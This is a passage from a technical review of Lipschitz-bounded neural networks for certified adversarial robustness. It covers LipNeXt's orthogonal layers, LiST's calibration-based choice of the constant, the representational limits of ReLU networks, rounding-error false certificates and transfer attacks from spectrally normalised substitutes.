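LOT (2022) replaces θ with the orthogonal matrix nearest to it. BRO (2025), the layer used in the network BRONet, applies a reflection, which preserves lengths. AOL (2022) and SLL (2023) do not require exact orthogonality. AOL divides each column of θ by a number large enough to keep the spectral norm at or below 1, while SLL builds the activation into a residual layer with the same limit. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which AOL and SLL layers became nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

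These formulas run inside the network, so every training step must compute and differentiate through them. The Cayley, LOT and BRO convolutions also use Fourier transforms, which turn a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. These multiplications use complex numbers, which current training software handles inefficiently. LiResNet (2023) avoids the formulas by estimating each block's constant with power iteration and penalising the product of the estimates, but Hu and colleagues found that its training sometimes overflowed in low-precision arithmetic.

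A known Lipschitz constant does not ensure useful margins, so these networks also need a suitable training loss. GloRo adds an artificial class whose score exceeds that of the strongest rival by √2 · L · ε. The correct class can outscore the artificial one only if the image's certified radius is greater than ε. LipNeXt uses a related loss, EMMA, which adjusts the required margin for each image according to its closest rival class.

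### How LipNeXt keeps the bound

LipNeXt starts with orthogonal weight matrices and keeps them orthogonal by optimising on the manifold of orthogonal matrices. Each update multiplies a weight matrix X by exp(Δ), where Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix (Δᵀ = −Δ) derived from the gradient. Since exp(Δ) is orthogonal, the product is too. Ordinary gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from X, which generally breaks orthogonality.

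Computing exp(Δ) exactly is slow for large matrices. But large networks train with small learning rates, around 0.001, so Δ is small and the first few terms of the exponential series are enough. Hu and colleagues use I + Δ + Δ²/2 when the Frobenius norm of Δ is below 0.05, add one or two more terms for larger updates, and compute the exact exponential when the norm is 1 or more. This adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update.

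In exact arithmetic, the three-term series lengthens a vector by at most about two parts in ten million. Such errors can accumulate over many steps, so at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) LipNeXt replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Every few steps it also returns to an earlier X and applies half of the update accumulated since, which stabilises training. Removing the end-of-epoch correction lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2% to 72.3%. The correction matters more for the proof than for accuracy, because a matrix that has drifted from orthogonality may have a Lipschitz constant above 1.

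The weight matrices mix the channels at a single position in the image. Most image networks combine neighbouring positions with convolutions, but a convolution rarely preserves length. For example, the kernel (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, yet it multiplies a row of equal values by 1.4 and shrinks a row that alternates between 1 and −1 to a fifth of its size. Hu and colleagues state a theorem that, for images that wrap around at the edges, a convolution within one channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may flip its sign. The theorem fails for very small images. On a ring of three pixels, for instance, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves every distance. The theorem holds when the image is at least about twice as wide as the kernel. LipNeXt's certificate doesn't depend on it, because a shift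 preserves length on an image of any size.

LipNeXt therefore shifts channels directly. One sixteenth of them move one position to the left, and equal shares move right, up and down, while the remaining three quarters stay in place. Values that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. This only rearranges the numbers, so the constant is exactly 1. A complete block computes

σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b),

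where S is the shift, M and R are orthogonal matrices, and σ is the activation. Multiplying by R before the shift and by its transpose afterwards lets each block move a different mixture of channels. The learned offsets p and b don't affect distances, since they add the same amount to every input. The offset p also tells the network where each position lies, which the wrap-around would otherwise hide.

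On CIFAR-10, removing the shift lowered certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting all the channels gave 67.4%, perhaps because no channel then retained its original position. Filling the edges with zeros instead of wrapping around gave 72.6%. Zero-filling keeps the certificate valid because it cannot increase a distance, but it discards the values at the edge.

The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fixed share β of the channels (0.75 by default) and leaves the others unchanged. Two absolute values never differ by more than the original numbers do, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Away from zero, its slope is always 1 or −1, whereas ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs, so changes within that range do not affect its output.

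Before classification, LipNeXt reduces each channel to the L2 norm of its values across all positions. The norms of two vectors never differ by more than the distance between the vectors, so this pooling also has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Averaging the values, as many networks do, would satisfy the same bound, but loosely. The average of 64 values has a constant of 1/8, so the scores and their margins could shrink by a factor of eight while the certificate was still computed with a constant of 1.

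### Clean and certified accuracy

The table compares networks trained on CIFAR-10 without additional images. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and all accuracies are in per cent. Hu and colleagues measured LipNeXt themselves and compiled the other results.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
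| SOC | 27 million | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| LOT | 18 million | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

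Size alone doesn't explain LipNeXt's advantage, because the smaller version has slightly fewer parameters than BRONet and about the same clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher at 36/255 and 3.4 points higher at 108/255. AOL and SLL have higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt at 108/255, but their clean accuracy is about ten points lower. Hu and colleagues mention AOL as the only exception to LipNeXt's lead and overlook SLL. Quadrupling the parameters raised LipNeXt's clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii, a drop they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

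On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200, the larger LipNeXt improved at every radius.

| Network and dataset | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, CIFAR-100 | 68 million | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-100 | 64 million | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
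| BRONet, Tiny-ImageNet | 75 million | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| LipNeXt, Tiny-ImageNet | 64 million | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| LipNeXt, Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

Additional training images helped more than the change of architecture. Hu and colleagues used images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network, with generated images | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
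|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| BRONet, CIFAR-100 | 68 million | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255, the generated images added 12.0 points for BRONet and 11.6 for the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt. With these images, LipNeXt leads BRONet by only 0.4 points, using nearly four times as many parameters. Hu and colleagues don't report results for the 64-million-parameter version with generated images, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the architecture. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% of certified accuracy, so continued gains would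 require exponentially more images.

Lipschitz-based certification had been weakest on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger photographs. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, so each network has its own clean accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
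| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues highlight gains for LipNeXt of 3% at radius 36/255 and 8% at radius 1. The 3% gain is over BRONet trained without generated images. LipNeXt leads BRONet trained with them by half a point. The 8% gain is over a network about 39 times smaller.

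The scaling results are stronger evidence for the design. On 400 of the ImageNet classes at radius 1, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, and the gain per step did not diminish. Extra depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% at 8 layers to 26.9% at 64, and was 26.8% at 128. Each training epoch on eight graphics processors took 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter LipNeXt, compared with 10.5 for the much smaller BRONet.

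### Comparison with adversarial training and randomised smoothing

Brau and colleagues give 74% as the highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, achieved by an adversarially trained network that learned from 300 million generated images. This figure isn't directly comparable with LipNeXt's 81.7% at 36/255, which is certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues don't state the norm or budget behind the 74%. If it refers to the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attacker could make changes with an L2 length of up to 1.74, about twelve times LipNeXt's radius.

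Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an attack may miss adversarial examples, while certified accuracy is a lower bound, because a certificate may be too cautious. For the largest CIFAR-10 LipNeXt, the true robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255 lies between the certified 81.7% and the clean 92.7%. Attacking the network within this radius would lower the upper bound, but Hu and colleagues report no such test. Comparing LipNeXt with an adversarially trained network would require attacking both with the same norm and budget.

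An L2 certificate provides little protection against an L-infinity attacker, who can change every value at once. On CIFAR-10, a certified L2 radius of 36/255 covers an L-infinity budget of only 0.65/255, less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale, and a radius of 108/255 covers 1.95/255. The mismatch grows with image size, so at a common ImageNet resolution of 224 × 224, even an L2 radius of 1 covers only about 0.66/255.

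The margin certificate also works for L-infinity if L is measured in that norm, with 2 in place of √2. But orthogonal layers lose their advantage there, because the L-infinity constant of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, which can reach 32 for a 1,024 × 1,024 orthogonal matrix, so direct L-infinity certificates need layers designed for that norm.

Randomised smoothing, the main alternative for certifying large networks, adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p_A and p_B the probabilities of the two most common labels. The certified L2 radius is

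(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues show that this is also a Lipschitz certificate. After conversion by Φ⁻¹, each smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever network lies underneath. Smoothing can therefore use any classifier, including one with no useful Lipschitz bound of its own.

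But p_A and p_B have to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee can be wrong. Hu and colleagues put the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1%, which takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image. This much computation has limited most evaluations to 1,000 images or fewer, whereas a Lipschitz certificate needs one run. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference when labelling every pixel of an image, with a Lipschitz method that was about 600 times faster than smoothing and gave comparable certificates.

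According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks are the two leading approaches for L2. It also reports that converting smoothing's L2 guarantees to L-infinity gives state-of-the-art certified robustness in that norm, despite the loss in conversion. Hu and colleagues included a radius of 1 because papers on smoothing often use it, but they compare LipNeXt only with other Lipschitz networks. Their results show that LipNeXt outperforms those networks at that radius, but not how it compares with smoothing.

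### When rounding breaks the proof

Power iteration can underestimate a spectral norm, so a certifier that relies on it may use too small an L and certify too large a radius. Gram iteration, which works on the whole matrix instead of a single vector, avoids this error by giving an upper bound. Brau and colleagues also describe programming flaws in the original GloRo software. In one demonstration, the software certified a network on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

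Even a correct certifier usually assumes exact arithmetic, while real networks round the result of every operation. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network as run has no Lipschitz constant. Murray used a certifier with a formally verified implementation to test whether certificates are conservative enough to make up for this. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a search found false certificates for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, but only at radii of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. It found none among the test images at the usual test radii. The problem is therefore small in practice for honestly trained networks like these.

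An attacker who can alter the weights can make rounding errors a serious problem. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude. Of the 9,549 images that the certifier still accepted at a radius of 0.3, at least 24 had a nearby image that the network classified differently. On CIFAR-10, the same change produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total.

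Murray corrects for rounding error by computing an upper bound on it across the whole region around the input and subtracting that bound from the margin. This reduced the CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy at radius 0.141 from 36.0% to 17.0%, and measuring the actual errors in a higher-precision run brought it back to 27.5%. On four other image tasks, subtracting the bound lowered certified accuracy by at most three points. These were fully connected ReLU networks, so the figures do not carry over to LipNeXt. However, LipNeXt's certificates assume exact arithmetic, and it trains in bfloat16, which keeps 8 significant binary digits compared with 24 in the 32-bit format. Randomised smoothing's small false-certificate rate is therefore a weaker argument against it than Hu and colleagues suggest, because their own guarantees also have a gap due to rounding error, and they do not report its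 size.

### Lipschitz-bounded transformers

LipNeXt borrows parts of its layout from transformers but leaves out attention, since standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz bound. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) keeps attention but divides the dot products by the vector dimension d instead of its square root, which limits the constant as long as the activations stay bounded. It also replaces residual sums with weighted averages, removes layer normalisation, and limits the weight norms after every training step. Its constants refer to the largest root-mean-square change in any token's vector, so they are not comparable with the L2 constants above. With 145 million parameters and a bound of 10, a language model reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline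 required four times as much training text and raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴, which is useless for certification. The true constant is probably far smaller, because the largest activation observed was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. On the smaller, easier task of predicting Shakespeare's text, a model with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

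## What a Lipschitz bound costs in accuracy: the LiST experiments

Networks with a certified Lipschitz bound misclassify more unaltered images than ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 93% accuracy, while the much larger LipNeXt reaches 85.0% without extra training images. The bound may prevent the network from learning a complicated enough decision boundary, or training with the usual loss may fail to find one that the network could represent. *LiST* (Lipschitz Scaling Training, July 2026) provides evidence about these two explanations because it adjusts the Lipschitz constant during training, whereas earlier certified networks usually fixed it at 1.

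### Rescaling and temperature

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that the bound does not restrict the decision boundary. Dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing its decisions. Requiring L = 1 therefore does not rule out any classifier, although it does restrict regression, where the size of the output matters. Béthune and colleagues also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. This shows that such networks can memorise a difficult training set, but not that they do well on new images.

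Rescaling an ordinary network changes neither its accuracy nor its certified radii, which stay small. Accuracy falls when training must produce wide margins as well as correct labels, and the balance between the two depends on the loss function.

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network has two classes and gives the correct one a margin of 0.5. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, assigns that class

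1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.62.

The prediction is correct, but cross-entropy still penalises the low probability, so training still pushes towards a wider margin. Dividing the scores by a temperature τ = 0.05 raises the margin to 10 and the probability to 0.99995, so this image has almost no further influence on training. The division also multiplies L by 1/τ, which makes it 20. The certified radius therefore stays the same, at 0.5/√2 = 0.35 before the division and 10/(20√2) = 0.35 after it.

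Temperature changes what the network learns because it changes which images influence training most. The loss pushes each image's margin upwards with a force of (1 − p)/τ, where p is the probability of the correct class. At τ = 1, the push on an image that the network narrowly misclassifies, with a margin of −0.05, is only 1.4 times as strong as the push on the image above. At τ = 0.05, it is about 16,000 times as strong. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot widen all its margins freely, so at high temperature it may misclassify difficult images in order to widen the margins of easy ones.

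Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the poor accuracy reported for 1-Lipschitz networks to the loss's default temperature of 1. After tuning the loss, they reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. They also worked out that training approaches the highest possible accuracy on the training data as the temperature falls towards zero, and the classifier with the largest average certificate as it rises, counting certificates on misclassified images as negative. That classifier can be almost as bad as guessing, even when the two classes do not overlap.

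### How LiST chooses the constant

LiST uses calibration to choose L. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the images to which it assigns a confidence of 80%. Temperature scaling, the standard correction, chooses the divisor T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out images. T is above 1 for an overconfident network and below 1 for an underconfident one. LiST uses T as feedback during training:

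1. Train for one epoch with the product bound set to the current L. The ResNet-18 spreads this bound evenly over 18 layers, each with a spectral norm of L^(1/18).
2. Compute T on a tenth of the training images, which LiST holds out for this purpose.
3. Replace L with L/T, which tightens the bound if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident.
4. Repeat until L varies by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs. On CIFAR-10 this takes about 2,200 epochs.
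5. Fix L, return the held-out images to the training set, and train for another 100 epochs.

On CIFAR-10, starting values of L from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of one another. The final L was about 34.7, which corresponds to a spectral norm of about 1.22 per layer. *LiST* proves that if the trained network changes continuously with L and moves from underconfidence to overconfidence as L grows, at least one calibrated value of L exists, but it does not prove that this value is unique.

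Among networks trained with different Lipschitz constants, calibration was best near L = 32. A network trained with L = 1 was best calibrated when its scores were multiplied by about 1.85, so rescaling a trained network's scores does not reveal the best L. Rescaling changes only the confidence, whereas training with a larger L produces a different and more accurate classifier.

### Accuracy, robustness and calibration

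The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The unconstrained baselines were ResNet-18 networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, one of two losses designed to reduce overconfidence (label smoothing or focal loss), or one of two forms of adversarial training. The Lipschitz baselines had fixed values of L from 1 to 128. All Lipschitz networks used orthogonal layers, so the experiments controlled the product bound in the L2 norm.

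The table shows selected CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, averaged over three runs. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured over groups of images with similar confidence. The attack was AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5, and the certificates are for an L2 radius of 36/255, about 0.14.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
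|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.95 | 4.72 | 0.28 | – |
| Focal loss | 93.08 | 1.68 | 0.13 | – |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 86.99 | 7.67 | 61.88 | – |
| L = 1 | 63.14 | 23.02 | 47.45 | 55.89 |
| L = 4 | 78.17 | 13.46 | 51.80 | 62.12 |
| L = 16 | 85.49 | 3.21 | 46.14 | 47.20 |
| L = 32 | 86.73 | 1.60 | 41.93 | 30.83 |
| L = 128 | 88.55 | 5.51 | 32.76 | 0.77 |
| LiST | 86.59 | 0.79 | 43.29 | 34.52 |
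| LiST with offset 3 | 76.93 | 1.17 | 53.04 | 63.06 |

In principle, each fixed-L network corresponds to a 1-Lipschitz network trained at temperature 1/L. Raising L from 1 to 4 improved every measure and raised clean accuracy by 15 points. The poor result at L = 1 therefore reflects a badly chosen loss scale more than a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Above L = 4 there is such a trade-off, as clean accuracy rises while certified accuracy and accuracy under attack fall.

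Even at L = 128, where the certificates have almost disappeared, clean accuracy is 4.4 points below that of the ordinary network. The rescaling argument does not explain this gap. An ordinary ResNet-18 divided by its Lipschitz constant is 1-Lipschitz, but its layers are not orthogonal, so an orthogonal network of the same size may not be able to represent the same function. The Lipschitz networks also subtract the batch mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as full batch normalisation would, and *LiST* does not separate the effect of this from that of orthogonality.

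The certificates become much too conservative as L grows. At L = 128, they cover under 1% of images at radius 0.14, yet AutoAttack failed on about a third of images with perturbations up to 3.5 times as large. Unless AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples, the network's output changes much more slowly around these images than its product bound suggests. Adversarial training gave about the same clean accuracy as LiST and 18.6 points higher accuracy under attack, but it provides no certificate.

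LiST and a fixed-L network make a similar trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. With the offset, which subtracts 3 from the correct class's score during training and so requires a wider margin, LiST's clean accuracy was 1.2 points lower than the L = 4 network's and its certified accuracy was 0.9 points higher. LiST was also far better calibrated, but *LiST* tested every baseline without temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by one well-chosen number. This would probably remove most of the L = 4 network's calibration error without changing any prediction or certified radius. LiST's practical advantage is therefore that it produces a calibrated network without a search over L.

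The certified accuracy of 34.52% is also uncertain. *LiST* reports a second set of results for the full CIFAR-10 training set, with a final L of 34.66, in which certified accuracy is 25.78% and clean accuracy is nearly the same. *LiST* does not explain the difference, which is about five times the reported standard deviation across runs. If the lower figure is correct, LiST has lower certified accuracy than the network with L fixed at 32.

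On CIFAR-100, LiST settled at L = 25.0, with 57.3% clean accuracy, 21.3% accuracy under attack, 10.4% certified accuracy and a calibration error of 1.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet, it settled at L = 14.7, with 42.8% clean accuracy, 21.5% under attack, 12.9% certified and a calibration error of 2.1%. These results come from single runs. Returning the held-out images to the training set raised clean accuracy by at most 0.5 points on any dataset.

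A calibrated network isn't necessarily the most robust one. When *LiST* reduced the CIFAR-10 training set from 50,000 images to 10,000, L fell from 34.7 to 15.7. Clean accuracy dropped from 86.9% to 77.4%, but certified accuracy rose from 25.8% to 37.6%. *LiST* attributes the smaller L to a simpler task, although the task had not changed. More likely, a network trained on fewer images is more overconfident on held-out images, so the method tightens the bound.

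The trade-off also depends on the architecture. At L = 16, the ResNet-18 had about the same clean accuracy as the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, but its certified accuracy was 26 points lower at the same radius. Some of the accuracy loss in the LiST experiments therefore comes from the network and its training, and a better design can reduce it.

### What ReLU networks with bounded layers cannot represent

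Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, showed that for some functions no ReLU network can have a product bound as small as the function's true constant. Their example is the absolute value |x|, which has a constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, 1). Each has a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2. In the L-infinity norm, the two matrices have norms of 1 and 2, which also gives 2.

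Huster and colleagues proved that, in the L-infinity norm, no ReLU network can represent |x| with a product bound below 2. Their proof adds the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope along a line to the sizes of the slopes at the two ends. This total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for |x|, and at most 2k for a ReLU network with product bound k. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine turns has a total of 20, so it needs a product bound of at least 10. A certificate based on that bound would be at most a tenth as large as one based on the true constant of 1.

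This result limits certificates more than accuracy. A ReLU network with a product bound of 1 can still represent |x|/2, which gives the same decisions with half the margin. But training a network for wide margins under a tight bound may reduce its accuracy. When Huster and colleagues penalised the product bound of a two-layer MNIST network, the certified region grew at first. Stronger penalties reduced clean accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the region. The same happened on the training images, which suggests that the networks were underfitting.

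Huster and colleagues also claim that their limit carries over to L2, but their argument wrongly assumes that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its L-infinity norm. The column (1, 1) has a spectral norm of √2 and an L-infinity norm of 1. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves a separate result for L2. It applies to networks with a single output, layers with spectral norms of at most 1, and an activation that, like ReLU, is 1-Lipschitz, never decreases and acts on each unit separately. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear.

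This is because no layer can lengthen the gradient as it passes backwards, so every layer must preserve its length. ReLU preserves the length only if every unit that affects the output is positive, and then it leaves its input unchanged. The theorem rules out an exact representation of |x| but does not establish how well a deep ReLU network can approximate it.

### Sorting as an activation

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values in each group. Sorting is nonlinear, but it only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient. With groups of two, a network can represent |x| exactly using two weight matrices that each have a spectral norm of 1, which gives a product bound of 1. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting puts the larger value first to give (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the second layer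 multiplies by the row (1/√2, −1/√2) to return |x|.

Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired. The proof requires every weight matrix after the first to have a bounded L-infinity norm. They left open whether the result holds when every layer instead has a bounded spectral norm, as in most certified networks, though they found no function that such networks failed to approximate in practice. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a similar result for a class of 1-Lipschitz residual networks.

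To compare activations, Anil and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks to maximise the difference between their average scores on two sets of points. They chose the sets so that the largest possible difference was 1. With 128 input dimensions and three layers, ReLU reached 0.51, sorting in pairs reached 0.87, and sorting the whole layer reached 1.00. With 512 dimensions, the figures were 0.46, 0.72 and 1.00.

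They repeated the task with real and generated CIFAR-10 images, where the best possible difference is unknown but a higher score is still better:

| Activation | Spectral normalisation | Orthogonal layers |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| Sorting in pairs | 1.62 | 2.08 |

Both the activation and the layer constraint affect the scores, and spectral normalisation with ReLU performed worst. The scores measure how well a network uses the slope that the bound allows, but not its accuracy on new images. The Lipschitz networks in the LiST experiments already combine orthogonal layers with sorting in pairs, so their remaining loss of accuracy has other causes.

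### Distances between classes

A robust and accurate classifier can exist only if images of different classes are far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in the L-infinity norm. On CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, and no test image was closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. An attack usually changes each pixel value by at most 0.031, which is less than half of either distance, so it cannot make two such images identical even if it perturbs both. MNIST was also well separated, as were SVHN and a subset of ImageNet once Yang and colleagues set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images.

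They then proved that such a classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. For each class, the classifier divides the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of that class by r, then chooses the class with the smallest result. An image has a value of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. Changing the image by less than r changes each value by less than 1, so the prediction stays the same. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues describe the function as locally Lipschitz, but the triangle inequality gives the same bound everywhere.

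Huster and colleagues had made a similar argument for L2. They found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. In principle, a Lipschitz function could therefore certify these images at a radius of 2.29, about 16 times the 36/255 used to test LiST.

These constructions require knowing every possible member of each class. Built from only the training images, they resemble nearest-neighbour classifiers, and Huster and colleagues expect their own version to generalise poorly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances in a finite dataset do not prove that the underlying classes are separate.

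The separation between classes weakens one argument that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which no highly accurate classifier can be robust. Yang and colleagues point out that the classes in that problem overlap, and that the result applies only to perturbations at least as large as the distance between the class averages.

Yang and colleagues then examined what existing training methods achieve. For each test image, they searched within the attack budget for the largest ratio of output change to input change, measuring output change as the sum of the absolute changes in the scores. They averaged these ratios over the images to estimate a local Lipschitz constant. The attack was 10-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.031. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the predictions for an image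 and its perturbed copy.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Training–test gap under PGD (points) | Local constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 425.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7 | 21.3 | 3.9 | 28.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.5 | 49.9 | 26.2 |
| TRADES | 84.5 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 13.1 |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7 | 52.3 | 26.5 | 8.1 |

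A small local Lipschitz constant isn't enough for robustness. The gradient penalty and adversarial training gave similar constants, but adversarial training was twice as accurate under attack. It classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly, so its main weakness was in generalising to new images. Dropout reduced the gap between training and test accuracy for TRADES and improved its robustness. For plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout also narrowed the gap, but accuracy under attack fell from 43.5% to 43.1% and the local constant rose from 26.2 to 31.6. Clean accuracy for TRADES with dropout was still nine points below that of ordinary training.

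*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. BRONet and LipNeXt gained about 12 points in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with generated images, which supports this view. More data can therefore reduce the accuracy lost to a Lipschitz bound, but no experiment has yet shown that it can eliminate the loss.

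## Attacks made on spectrally normalised substitute models

The constraints described so far protect the network that has them, but an attacker can also impose one on a substitute model. Wang and Farnia (2023) tested how this affects transfer in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They capped the spectral norm of every layer of the substitute at a value β, kept the attack budget fixed, and counted how often the resulting examples fooled ordinary networks. With an AlexNet substitute on CIFAR-10, the cap raised the transfer rate to a VGG-16 target from 10.5% to 16.2%.

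Wang and Farnia attribute such gains to generalisation, arguing that a substitute that performs almost as well on new images as on its training images produces attacks that also work on other networks. Their results are better evidence for the effect of normalisation than for this explanation.

### Transfer as a game

The argument starts from a game that Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, proposed for attackers who know only what class of networks the target belongs to, such as its architecture. The attacker chooses perturbations that raise the loss, and an opponent picks the network in the class that has the lowest loss on the perturbed images. If δ(x, y) is the perturbation added to an image x with label y, the attack's transfer score is

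T(δ) = the minimum, over all networks f in the class, of the average of ℓ(f(x + δ(x, y)), y).

Every network in the class has at least this average loss on the attacked images, so a high score guarantees that the attack raises the loss of any target in the class.

Bose and colleagues solved the game for linear classifiers with two classes and an L-infinity budget of ε. The best attack is a single FGSM step computed on a classifier trained with a loss that penalises ε times the sum of its absolute weights. That sum is the Lipschitz constant of the classifier's score when input changes are measured in L-infinity. In this simple case, the best substitute for attacking the whole class of linear classifiers is therefore one trained with a Lipschitz penalty.

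The result doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. The general proof that the game has an equilibrium requires that averaging the outputs of any two classifiers in the class gives another member of the class, which is usually false for networks of a fixed architecture. The score also probably understates how well the attack would work in practice, because the opponent may pick a network that fits the attacked images. A target trained only on unaltered images will usually do worse on those images.

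### The bound on the generalisation gap

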